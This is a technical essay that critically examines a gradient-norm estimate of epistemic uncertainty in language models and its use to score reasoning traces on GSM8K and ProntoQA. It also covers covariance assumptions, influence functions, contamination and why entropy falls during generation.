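Statisticians call this the delta method. It still contains the enormous covariance matrix. Grünefeld and colleagues remove it by assuming that the covariance is isotropic, meaning that all parameters are equally uncertain and their uncertainties are uncorrelated. Cov(θ) is then σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and

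Var(p) ≈ σ² gᵀg = σ²‖g‖²

The constant σ² is unknown, but it multiplies every score from the same model, so dropping it doesn't change their order. This leaves ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. In effect, it measures how strongly the probability of an output would respond to small random changes in all the weights. The same expansion gives p(1 − p), calculated at θ*, as the aleatoric estimate.

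For a sequence of T tokens, the natural quantity would be the probability of the whole sequence, but this shrinks exponentially with length. Grünefeld and colleagues use the average of the token probabilities instead. If gₜ is the gradient for token t, the score is the squared length of the average gradient:

‖(1/T) Σ gₜ‖² = (1/T²) (Σ ‖gₜ‖² + Σ gₜᵀgₛ)

The last sum runs over all pairs of different tokens. It is positive if the same weight changes tend to raise or lower many of the token probabilities together. If 100 tokens each have a gradient of length 1, the sequence scores 1 if the gradients are identical but only 0.01 if they are all at right angles. A long output can therefore have a low score simply because its tokens depend on the weights in unrelated ways.

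The calculation needs one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. In tests on an H100 graphics processor, it took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, while methods that sample several answers took about 3 to 11 seconds. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, which Grünefeld also led, applies the estimate to reasoning traces.

### Comparison with a sampled posterior

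To check the estimate, Grünefeld and colleagues built problems small enough that they could sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). They compared ‖g‖² with the variance of the predicted probability across those samples. Their main measure was Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank all inputs in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

Across six classification problems, the correlation ranged from 0.44 for two classes arranged in concentric rings to 0.99 for two classes separated by a linear boundary. The Laplace approximation, which uses the same linear expansion with an estimated covariance, reached only 0.46 on the rings, so the isotropy assumption was probably not the main source of error there.

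The isotropy assumption, that the data constrain all combinations of parameters equally, clearly failed in regression. For a network with 97 parameters fitted to a nonlinear function, the gradient norm had a correlation of 0.81 and the Laplace approximation 0.97. The curvature of the loss, described by the Hessian matrix, was about 15,000 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest, so the data constrained some combinations of parameters far more tightly than others.

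Grünefeld and colleagues expect the assumption to hold better with scale, and tested this on the rings problem with networks of increasing size. The correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell as low as 0.66 at intermediate sizes, and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. They describe this as a U shape, although the middle of the curve is uneven (0.89, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.66 for four successive sizes). The correlation began to recover at roughly the size where parameters outnumbered training examples.

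For larger networks they replaced MCMC with mean-field variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. The rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or higher up to 67 million parameters. Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, rose from 0.64 to 0.79 and then fell to 0.70 at the largest size. But mean-field inference assumes that the parameters are uncorrelated, which is part of the assumption being tested. They apply the estimate to language models with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters or more, and acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee at that scale.

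These experiments compare the gradient norm with posterior variance, not with distance from the training data, and Grünefeld and colleagues deliberately avoided using out-of-distribution detection as a test. They argue that Bayesian epistemic uncertainty depends on which parameters are plausible, "not on distance from training data alone". This is hard to reconcile with the later interpretation of a falling score as movement towards the training data.

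### Question-answering results

Grünefeld and colleagues also tested whether their estimates predict when four language models answer correctly. They used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table gives the average AUROC for each method. Naive entropy and semantic entropy both compare several sampled answers, but semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

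| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The gradient norm alone performed close to chance on TriviaQA and only slightly better on TruthfulQA. Most of the combined score's performance came from the aleatoric part, which requires no gradient. Adding the gradient norm gave a small but statistically significant improvement on TruthfulQA and no significant improvement on TriviaQA.

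Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that parameter-level uncertainty helps when the popular answer to a question differs from the true one, as in TruthfulQA. On questions of factual recall, a model may have memorized a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the gradient norm reached 0.63 on TruthfulQA but only 0.42 on TriviaQA. They conclude that the results vary too much for judging individual answers reliably.

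Scores also failed to transfer between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a classifier to the scores of three models and tested it on the fourth, average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, whether or not they included the aleatoric score. With the gradient norm alone, AUROC for Phi-4 on TruthfulQA was 0.37, so the relationship learned from the other models was reversed. Each model has its own unknown σ², and dividing by the squared length of the parameter vector didn't correct for this, so the same score can mean different things in different models. Within one model, σ² is constant, so it can't explain why a score falls as the model generates text.

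### What the identity assumption discards

In the formula gᵀ Cov(θ) g, the covariance reflects which inputs the training data covered. If many examples constrain some combination of parameters, that combination has low variance, and predictions that depend on it have low uncertainty. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix discards this information. The training data can then affect the score only through the trained parameters, which determine the gradient.

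In linear regression, even that influence disappears. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows this. Suppose a model predicts wᵀx from two features and has 100 training examples at (10, 0) and 4 at (0, 1). The exact variance of a prediction, up to a constant factor for the noise, is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where the rows of X are the training inputs. Here XᵀX is diagonal, with entries 10,000 and 4.

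| Input | Training examples there | Exact variance term | Score with identity covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The exact term is 25 times as large for the input with 4 examples as for the input with 100. With the identity matrix, the order reverses, and the input with 100 examples appears 100 times as uncertain as the one with 4. This happens because the gradient of wᵀx with respect to w is x, so the score with the identity matrix is the squared distance from the origin, regardless of where the training data lie.

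An experiment by Grünefeld and colleagues shows a similar difference in a neural network. They trained a classifier on the XOR problem, in which diagonally opposite quadrants belong to the same class, and then estimated the covariance from only the top or only the bottom half of the data. Each estimate gave lower uncertainty in the half that supplied its data than in the other half. The ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 0.62 with the top-half data and 4.39 with the bottom-half data. The identity matrix gave a more even ratio of 1.45, and uncertainty was highest along the decision boundaries.

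They present this as an argument for the identity, because the network had learned from both halves and each partial covariance was therefore misleading. They add that anyone estimating the covariance of a language model has to use a substitute corpus with similar gaps. This is a good reason to avoid a covariance based on the wrong data. The identity avoids the problem because it contains no information about where the training data lie. But the closeness reading requires uncertainty to rise where data are absent, and in this experiment only the data-based estimates behaved that way.

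Grünefeld and colleagues reply that in large models the true covariance is close to the identity anyway. The loss of a large network is nearly flat in most directions, so its Hessian H has many eigenvalues near zero and is hard to invert. Researchers therefore add a constant λ along the diagonal, called damping, and invert H + λI. In directions where the curvature is much smaller than λ, the inverse is close to I/λ.

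How strongly this supports the identity depends on what λ represents. In the regression example, adding λ = 1 to the diagonal gives variance terms of 0.01 and 0.2, which are in the right order, but the order reverses once λ exceeds about 97. If λ reflects a real prior over the parameters, the resulting variances are correct. Grünefeld and colleagues note that weight decay, a standard part of training, amounts to an isotropic Gaussian prior. If λ is only there to make the inversion stable, a damped inverse close to the identity provides little information about the actual posterior. Even with a real prior, the covariance differs from the identity only in the few directions that the data constrained, so those directions contain the information about coverage.

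Direct evidence from a language model also supports the reply. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on newsgroup posts. They then compared scores from several covariances with scores from a Hessian computed from all their samples. Scores from the identity matrix had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the Hessian scores, higher than those from any covariance estimated from a single subject area (0.920 to 0.962).

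This is a strong result for ranking ordinary inputs, but the setting favors the identity. The covariance included only the 15,380 parameters of the final classification layer. Each proxy estimate used 200 samples, which can constrain at most 200 directions. Because λ was 1, the damped inverse was exactly the identity in all the remaining directions. Pooling the samples still left most directions unconstrained. The test posts came from the same 20 newsgroups as the training posts, so the correlation doesn't show how the score behaves on unfamiliar text.

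Research on data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for an output, offers a different kind of test. Its main tool, the influence function, multiplies the gradient of a query, an inverse Hessian, and the gradient of a training example. Here too, many researchers replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate Hessians gave better attributions, although only in small networks trained on images of digits, and the gains shrank as training converged.

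In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with language models similar to GPT-2. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The identity was consistently the weakest of the three approximations they compared. However, they also cite work on fine-tuning in which the identity often matched a more elaborate method, so the evidence is mixed.

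In some tests, the choice of covariance matters less than whether the score uses gradients. Grünefeld and colleagues cite *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that damping overwhelms the Hessian in large models. But Li and colleagues list errors in approximating the inverse Hessian among the reasons that influence functions perform poorly. In one test, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful and 60 harmless examples, then tried to trace harmful outputs back to the harmful examples. With Llama 2, using the identity was right 29% of the time, and two Hessian-based methods were right 41% and 53% of the time. With Mistral, the figures were 35%, 35% and 8%. Comparing examples by their hidden representations was right about 98% of the time with both models. In this test, measuring closeness as distance between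 features worked much better than any of the gradient-based scores.

The gradient could still retain some trace of the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues cite research showing that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to shrink the loss gradients of individual training examples. The model was not trained on unfamiliar inputs, so their gradients may stay larger. But the loss on an output with probability p is −log p, so the gradient of p equals the gradient of the loss multiplied by −p. When p is small, an input can have a large loss gradient and still get a low score.

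### Low scores for improbable outputs

The factor p comes from the softmax function, and its effect is easy to calculate, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If zⱼ is the raw score of token j, the probability of token y changes with it at the rate

∂p_y/∂zⱼ = p_y(δ_yj − pⱼ)

where δ_yj is 1 if y and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. When p_y is close to 0, the first factor makes every one of these rates small. When p_y is close to 1, the factor in parentheses does so, because the other tokens have almost no probability.

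With only two possible tokens, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their raw scores. If that difference responds to the weights equally strongly in each case, the estimate is proportional to p²(1 − p)²:

| Probability of the output | p²(1 − p)² |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000098 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 0.000098 |

An output with a probability of 0.01 gets the same score as one with a probability of 0.99, about 1/640 of the score at 0.5. A low score can therefore mean that the model assigns the output a very low probability. This is partly justified, because a probability that averages 0.01 across plausible models can't vary much between them. But those models can all assign a token a low probability even if their training data contained nothing like the text around it.

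At the other extreme, the score can approach zero even when plausible models disagree strongly. One example is the previous section's logistic classifier, whose slope has a mean and a variance of 1. The slope is its only parameter, so the identity covariance is exactly right, and any error comes from the linear expansion. Between x = 2 and x = 10, the true variance of the predicted probability rises from about 0.06 to 0.11, but the gradient-norm estimate falls from 0.04 to 0.0000002. At the mean slope, the predicted probability at x = 10 is almost 1, and a small change in the slope would barely affect it. The disagreement comes from negative slopes, which are too far from the mean for the estimate to capture.

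## What happens to uncertainty along a reasoning trace

In May 2026, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues used the gradient-norm estimate to score reasoning traces step by step. Their study is the source of the view that falling epistemic uncertainty means an output is getting closer to the training data. Wrong answers tended to have lower epistemic scores than right ones. If the scores measure closeness, the models' mistakes tended to be closer to the training data than their correct answers.

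### How the study measured a trace

The five models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 write their working and answer as ordinary text. Qwen 3 and a small version of DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which produce a separate section of reasoning before they answer. The questions came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and ProntoQA, which contains logic problems. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

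At every step of the trace, the researchers measured the model's uncertainty about the next token (trace uncertainty) and about the final answer it eventually gave (answer uncertainty). For example, if the final answer is "25%", trace uncertainty after 100 tokens is uncertainty about token 101, while answer uncertainty is uncertainty about "25%" given only those 100 tokens. Answer uncertainty can be calculated only after the model has finished, because the calculation uses the final answer.

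They used the same three measures for tokens and answers: entropy and p(1 − p), which they count as aleatoric, and the gradient-norm estimate, which they count as epistemic. Here p is the probability of the token or answer. Entropy and p(1 − p) can disagree. For example, an even split between two tokens and a 95% favorite with a long tail can both have about 1 bit of entropy, but p(1 − p) is 0.25 for either token in the split and about 0.05 for the favorite.

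Two targets and three measures give six series of numbers for each trace. Five features summarize each series:

- the mean over the first quarter of the trace
- the mean over the middle half
- the mean over the last quarter
- the slope of a straight line fitted to the series
- r², which is 1 if the line fits perfectly and 0 if it explains none of the variation

A series that declines steadily has a negative slope and an r² near 1. One that drops suddenly halfway through can have the same slope but a lower r².

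The researchers then trained two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and gradient boosting, to predict from these features whether the final answer was correct. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained separate classifiers for each model and dataset, using four fifths of the questions for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this until each fifth had been used once for testing. The results therefore apply to someone who already has many answers marked right or wrong from the same model on the same kind of question.

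The reasoning models could generate at most 2,048 tokens. If a trace reached this limit, the researchers forced the reasoning section to end, allowed 512 more tokens, and dropped the trace if it still contained no answer. They acknowledge that the limit may have distorted the results. Questions that need long traces are the most likely to be affected, and those may well be the hardest.

### How well the features predicted correct answers

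The best AUROC was 0.807 with full traces and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. The authors conclude from the 300-token result that it may be possible to detect errors early and stop or restart a trace. How early depends on the trace's length, since a short solution to a grade-school problem may be nearly complete after 300 tokens. A classifier that uses answer uncertainty would have to wait for the answer, so only the trace measures could help to decide whether to stop. Logistic regression on the trace measures alone gave AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.79 on full GSM8K traces.

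The small difference between 0.801 and 0.807 also suggests that the tokens after the first 300 add little to the prediction. In the fitted classifiers, the three means had the most weight at the beginning of a trace, and slope and r² became more important as the trace grew longer.

Greedy decoding makes these results harder to interpret because it produces only one trace per question, so every comparison between right and wrong traces also compares different questions. A hard question could make a model uncertain from the start and also more likely to fail. The classifier would then do well by detecting hard questions, even if the course of the reasoning didn't matter. Sampling several traces per question and comparing right and wrong traces for the same question would remove this problem.

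The authors report a marked improvement over two existing methods, but the developers of both had other purposes in mind. The first is self-certainty, which *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) defines as

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ log(V · p(j))

The sum runs over all n tokens of the output and, for each token, all V entries j in the vocabulary. The score is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, because V · p(j) is then 1 everywhere, and it rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated. It is meant for choosing the best of several sampled answers to one question. It needs no marked examples, whereas the trace classifiers learned from marked answers to the same kind of question.

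The other method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025). CRV maps which of a model's internal features influence one another during a reasoning step, and trains a classifier on the map's structure. With Llama 3.1, it reached an AUROC of 0.702 on GSM8K. But it was predicting whether a single step was wrong, which may well be harder than predicting whether the final answer was wrong. Entropy scored only 0.567 on single steps, while a classifier using the entropy features of whole traces reached 0.717 for the same model's final answers. Zhao and colleagues also designed CRV to investigate why steps fail, and describe it as too computationally demanding to be a practical verifier. The gap between 0.807 and 0.702 therefore doesn't show which method is better.

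### What each measure contributed

The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression when it uses the features of only one measure.

| Model | GSM8K: trace epistemic | GSM8K: answer epistemic | GSM8K: trace entropy | ProntoQA: trace epistemic | ProntoQA: answer epistemic | ProntoQA: trace entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
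| Qwen 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Trace epistemic uncertainty was useful on GSM8K for every model except Qwen 3, but on ProntoQA it was close to chance for every model except Llama 3.1. Trace entropy, which needs no gradients, did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, including all five on ProntoQA. Its score of 0.811 for Llama 3.1 on ProntoQA is slightly above the 0.807 given as the paper's best result, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between test folds.

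These figures don't show whether wrong answers come with high or low uncertainty. The classifier learns the direction of this relationship from the training examples, separately for each model, so it would perform equally well if the relationship were reversed. Finding the direction requires examining the features themselves.

### Lower epistemic scores for wrong answers

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues compared the average features of right and wrong traces within each model. Most kinds of uncertainty were higher in wrong traces early, midway and late. The clear exception was epistemic uncertainty about the answer, which was lower in wrong traces, even though epistemic uncertainty about the next token of the trace was higher.

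They interpret this to mean that a model heading for a wrong answer takes uncertain steps with relatively little support in the training data, but arrives at an answer that is "nonetheless closer to regions encountered during training". They contrast this with the usual expectation that an unfamiliar input raises epistemic uncertainty and a difficult one raises aleatoric uncertainty.

Such failures are plausible, because a model that loses track of a problem might fall back on a common kind of answer, as fine-tuned models gave a standard response to unfamiliar questions in the experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues. But the difference in answer epistemic uncertainty was too small to separate right from wrong answers well. With all five of its features, AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.57 and 0.68, so the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. On ProntoQA, AUROC was well above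 chance only for DeepSeek R1. The finding describes averages, and many individual wrong answers must have had higher epistemic scores than right ones.

### Which traces fall faster

For most of the measures, uncertainty fell less steeply in wrong traces than in correct ones. Trace epistemic uncertainty followed this pattern in Llama 3.1, where it stayed high throughout the wrong traces, but in the two reasoning models it fell more steeply when the answer was wrong. The paper's interpretation is that a reasoning model's steps move towards better-supported territory as it settles on a wrong answer.

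If they are right, a fall in epistemic uncertainty is not evidence that a reasoning model's answer is correct, and may even be a sign that it is wrong. But the evidence for the reversal is weak. For Qwen 3, all five features of trace epistemic uncertainty together, including slope, gave an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K and 0.53 on ProntoQA. For DeepSeek R1, they gave 0.74 on GSM8K but 0.50 on ProntoQA. Two models are also too few to show that reasoning training causes the reversal, since they differ from the other three in other ways too.

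The paper is inconsistent about how uncertainty declines. According to the abstract and results section, it usually falls more steeply in correct traces, but according to the discussion section, entropy and p(1 − p) fall more steeply in incorrect ones. The results section is the better guide because it describes the measured slopes for each model. The abstract and discussion also describe the decline as more linear in incorrect traces, but the results show this only for the reasoning models. In Llama 3.1, the decline was more linear in correct traces by almost every measure.

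Slopes are also hard to compare between traces of different lengths. A score that falls from 4 to 2 has a slope of −0.01 per token over 200 tokens, but only −0.002 over 1,000 tokens. Right and wrong traces may well differ in length. *U-Space* (2026), a study of when and why language models are uncertain, found that the number of generated tokens was related to correctness, although the distributions for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially.

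*U-Space* also tests the effect of length on its own. The researchers first obtained a model's answer with an empty reasoning section. They then asked the same question again with increasingly long counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on) in that section. They scored the same answer each time, after checking that the model would still give it under greedy decoding. The counting did not help solve the problem, yet uncertainty scores changed systematically as it grew longer. Some scores moved in opposite directions because they combine the values for individual tokens differently. A score can therefore rise or fall simply because there are more tokens, and this is one of several reasons unrelated to training data that uncertainty can fall.

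### A question about dice

A pair of traces that Qwen 3 generated for questions from GSM-Symbolic illustrates the method. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates so that the names and numbers could change while the logic of the solution stayed the same. The two versions here differ in the person's name and the size of the die. Both questions ask how much more likely, as a percentage, one result of a single roll is than two odd numbers in a row.

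In both traces, Qwen 3 correctly calculated the two probabilities as 50% and 25% and considered whether "how much more likely" meant their difference or their ratio. In one trace it chose the difference and answered 25%, which matches the reference answer. In the other it chose the ratio and answered 200%.

Entropy was higher throughout the wrong trace and fell less cleanly. Around token 500, where the model settled on the ratio, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. The authors identify this choice of ratio as the first visible error in the reasoning. But the signal had peaked many times before that, and the largest peaks in both traces came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading. The authors attribute those largest peaks to how the text splits into tokens. Someone who did not already know where the error was would have had trouble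 picking out the peak at token 500.

Choosing the ratio may not even have been an error. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) lists the original GSM8K question among several with ambiguous wording. The expected answer is 25%, but the paper notes that 100% is also arguable, since the first event is twice as likely as the second. The model's 200% is still wrong, because something twice as likely is only 100% more likely, but that mistake is in how it expressed the ratio. A worked solution to a similar dice question in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the probabilities without explaining why the question calls for a difference.

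A rise in uncertainty at that point may therefore come only from the question having two reasonable readings. Ambiguous questions also affect the main results, because they make some of the "correct" and "incorrect" labels debatable. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English questions in a subset of GSM8K to make them clearer.

The example also fits poorly with the idea that wrong answers are closer to the training data. The original question uses a six-sided die but gives the same two probabilities, 50% and 25%, and has the same reference answer, 25%. If the original was in Qwen 3's training data, a solution that ends in 25% is probably closer to it than one that ends in 200%.

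### Whether the wrong answers were closer

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues inferred closeness to the training data from the epistemic score and did not search any training corpus to measure it. An answer could have a low score for other reasons.

A low epistemic estimate can result from a low probability, because the gradient-norm estimate approaches zero for very improbable outputs as well as for very probable ones. A low probability also lowers p(1 − p), the aleatoric measure, but improbable wrong answers can still have higher aleatoric uncertainty than correct ones, as wrong answers generally did in the results. For example, suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.5 for the first half of the trace and 1 for the second half, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.15 until just before the model writes it. If the gradients of the raw scores are equally large throughout, the epistemic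 estimate is proportional to p²(1 − p)².

| | Average p(1 − p) | Average p²(1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Wrong answer | 0.128 | 0.016 |

The wrong answer has slightly higher aleatoric uncertainty and about half the epistemic uncertainty, as in the study. But the model gave it a low probability for almost the whole trace, and nothing in the example depends on the training data.

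Answer length could have a similar effect. For the three models without a separate reasoning section, the researchers normally counted everything after the last paragraph break as the answer, which can include a sentence or more of explanation. With the estimate that Grünefeld and colleagues derived, a longer answer can score lower simply because its tokens depend on the weights in unrelated ways. Length has no such effect on the average of p(1 − p). If models write longer closing paragraphs when they are wrong, perhaps because they restate more of the problem, their wrong answers would have lower epistemic scores without having lower aleatoric ones. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length and equal probability would show whether there is still a difference that closeness to the training data could explain.

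The choice of GSM8K creates another difficulty, because its questions are probably in the models' pretraining data, as the paper acknowledges. There is direct evidence of overlap for one of the model families. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a search for eight-token sequences found in both a test question and the pretraining corpus. By this measure, it classes 41% of GSM8K as contaminated. It estimates that the overlap raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.0 points and the score of the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, by 1.3 points.

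Mirzadeh and colleagues found less direct signs of contamination. They generated 50 versions of a set of 100 questions and compared models' scores on the new versions with those on the original. For 21 of 25 models, the original score was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions, often more than one standard deviation above the average. One explanation they offer is that the training data included the original questions.

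GSM8K comes with worked solutions, so any corpus that contains the whole dataset also contains the right answers. By membership or text overlap, those answers should then be closer to the training data than a model's mistakes, which is the opposite of the paper's interpretation of the epistemic scores. That interpretation could still hold for density or for distance in a model's features. For example, a wrong answer might follow a pattern that occurs in thousands of documents, while the right one matches a single page. Showing this would require measuring the corpus or the features, and the gradient norm measures neither.

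Researchers could make such a measurement with a model whose training data are public, such as OLMo, one of the four models in the earlier paper by Grünefeld and colleagues. They could search its corpus for the right and wrong answers it gives and the reasoning steps that lead to them, then check whether the passages with low epistemic scores have more text like them in the corpus.

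## Other reasons why entropy falls or rises during generation

Entropy can fall without the text getting any closer to the training data, as happens when a random 20-digit number is repeated. When the number first appears, all ten digits are equally likely at each position, so the best possible prediction has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per digit. If the number appears again, the model can copy it. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine has an entropy of about 0.11 bits per digit. There are 10²⁰ such numbers, so a new one almost certainly never occurred in the training corpus, and its second appearance is no closer to the corpus than its first.

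### Copying from the context

Transformers can copy with the help of induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence "a b c a b". An attention head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "b", an induction head attends to the position that came after the first "b", which holds "c", and makes "c" more probable as the next token. This process does not depend on what the tokens mean, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens.

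*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) measures copying with "repeat surprisal". A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. Repeat surprisal is the average surprisal of a word list the second time it appears, as a percentage of its average surprisal the first time. For the 20-digit number it would be about 0.4%. A follow-up, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), places the lists in a short story, in which Mary reads "patience, notion, movie", has a cup of coffee and reads the list again.

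Models also copy their own output, sometimes without end. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases, and entropy settled at low values as the cycles continued. Each repetition makes the next more likely because it adds another example to copy. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a repeated word rose with almost every additional repetition. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), after a sentence about a peaceful cemetery had repeated a few times, it was almost certain to keep repeating.

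Induction heads may not explain every loop. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that arose naturally with loops they induced by putting the repeated sequence in the prompt twice. Some attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, and others to only one. Entropy was low from the start in the natural loops but dropped sharply after the second cycle in the induced ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether loops come from the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, loops come from repetition in the training text. The evidence cited for this is an experiment in which the amount of repetition in the training data correlated strongly with the amount in the output. In the other, loops come from copying circuits in the trained network, such as induction heads. The accounts overlap, since repetition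 in the data affects whether induction heads form. But even if the first is right, the low entropy reflects how often text in the corpus repeats itself, and the sentence about the cemetery need not resemble anything in the corpus.

### Narrowing towards an answer

Each token a model writes rules out some continuations. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by guessing at random. The entropy of its eventual answer is 2 bits at first. It falls to 1 bit if the model writes "it can't be A or C", and to zero if the model then dismisses B, but the answer is still wrong three times out of four.

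Information theory guarantees this in general. If A is the answer that the model will eventually give, then

E[H(A | first t + 1 tokens)] ≤ E[H(A | first t tokens)]

where the averages are over texts sampled from the model. One more token can't, on average, make the eventual answer harder to predict. The inequality holds for any model, including an untrained one. It doesn't apply to next-token entropy, which can rise whenever a new sentence begins. Nor does it strictly apply to the answer uncertainty in the May 2026 trace study, which concerned an answer given immediately, before any further reasoning.

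In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered each question once directly and once after reasoning step by step. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong.

Better answers can't explain this. When Fu and colleagues looked only at questions for which a model chose the same option both times, the expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, still rose for all seven models, including from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1. In one example, a model was asked which option is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrongly described all four as symptoms, then chose the right option anyway, with about 10 percentage points more confidence than when it answered directly.

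Other evidence suggests that entropy doesn't always fall so smoothly when the reasoning is wrong. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, averaged next-token entropy over each reasoning step on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. This average fell towards zero in correct traces but stayed flat and noisy in incorrect ones. Question difficulty may explain some of this difference. When they sampled five traces per problem and picked the one with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 40% to 48% with one model but fell from 67% to 60% with another.

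In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 settings, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. They studied models' stated confidence in their answers, while Fu and colleagues studied the probability of the answer token. A model's token probability can become overconfident even if its stated confidence becomes more accurate.

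### Fixed formats

Text that follows a template is easy to predict. Once a model has written "So the answer", the next word is almost certainly "is". If 10 tokens of a response have an entropy of 2 bits each and 20 template tokens have 0.05 bits each, the average is 0.7 bits. Removing the template would raise the average to 2 bits without changing anything else in the response.

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared standard prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, whose worked examples show the model how to reason step by step. On tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, token entropy was substantially lower with the chain-of-thought prompts. The words "answer is" also had higher probabilities.

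They then counted how often solutions to grade-school math problems followed the structure of the worked examples. Prompts that led to this structure more often also led to more correct answers, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the model. But some of the prompts came from unrelated tasks, such as judging statements about sports, so they may have been less helpful for other reasons. The entropy comparison has a similar weakness, because a chain-of-thought prompt changes both the format and the amount of reasoning. Either change could lower entropy, and the model can also copy the template from the prompt.

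### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how entropy changes over an output with the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token, in nats)

The branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the measured entropy. An average entropy of 1 bit gives a branching factor of 2, and 3.3 bits gives about 10. The text was sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold about 90% of the probability.

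In most of their tests, the branching factor fell as the output grew longer, even when the prompt was a string of random tokens that gave the model no meaningful task. To find out why, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. They conclude that a model tends to become more predictable as it conditions on its own text, but they do not claim to know the mechanism.

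But the closeness reading also predicts this result, because a block of random tokens is unlike almost anything in the corpus, and the context becomes more ordinary as the model adds its own text.

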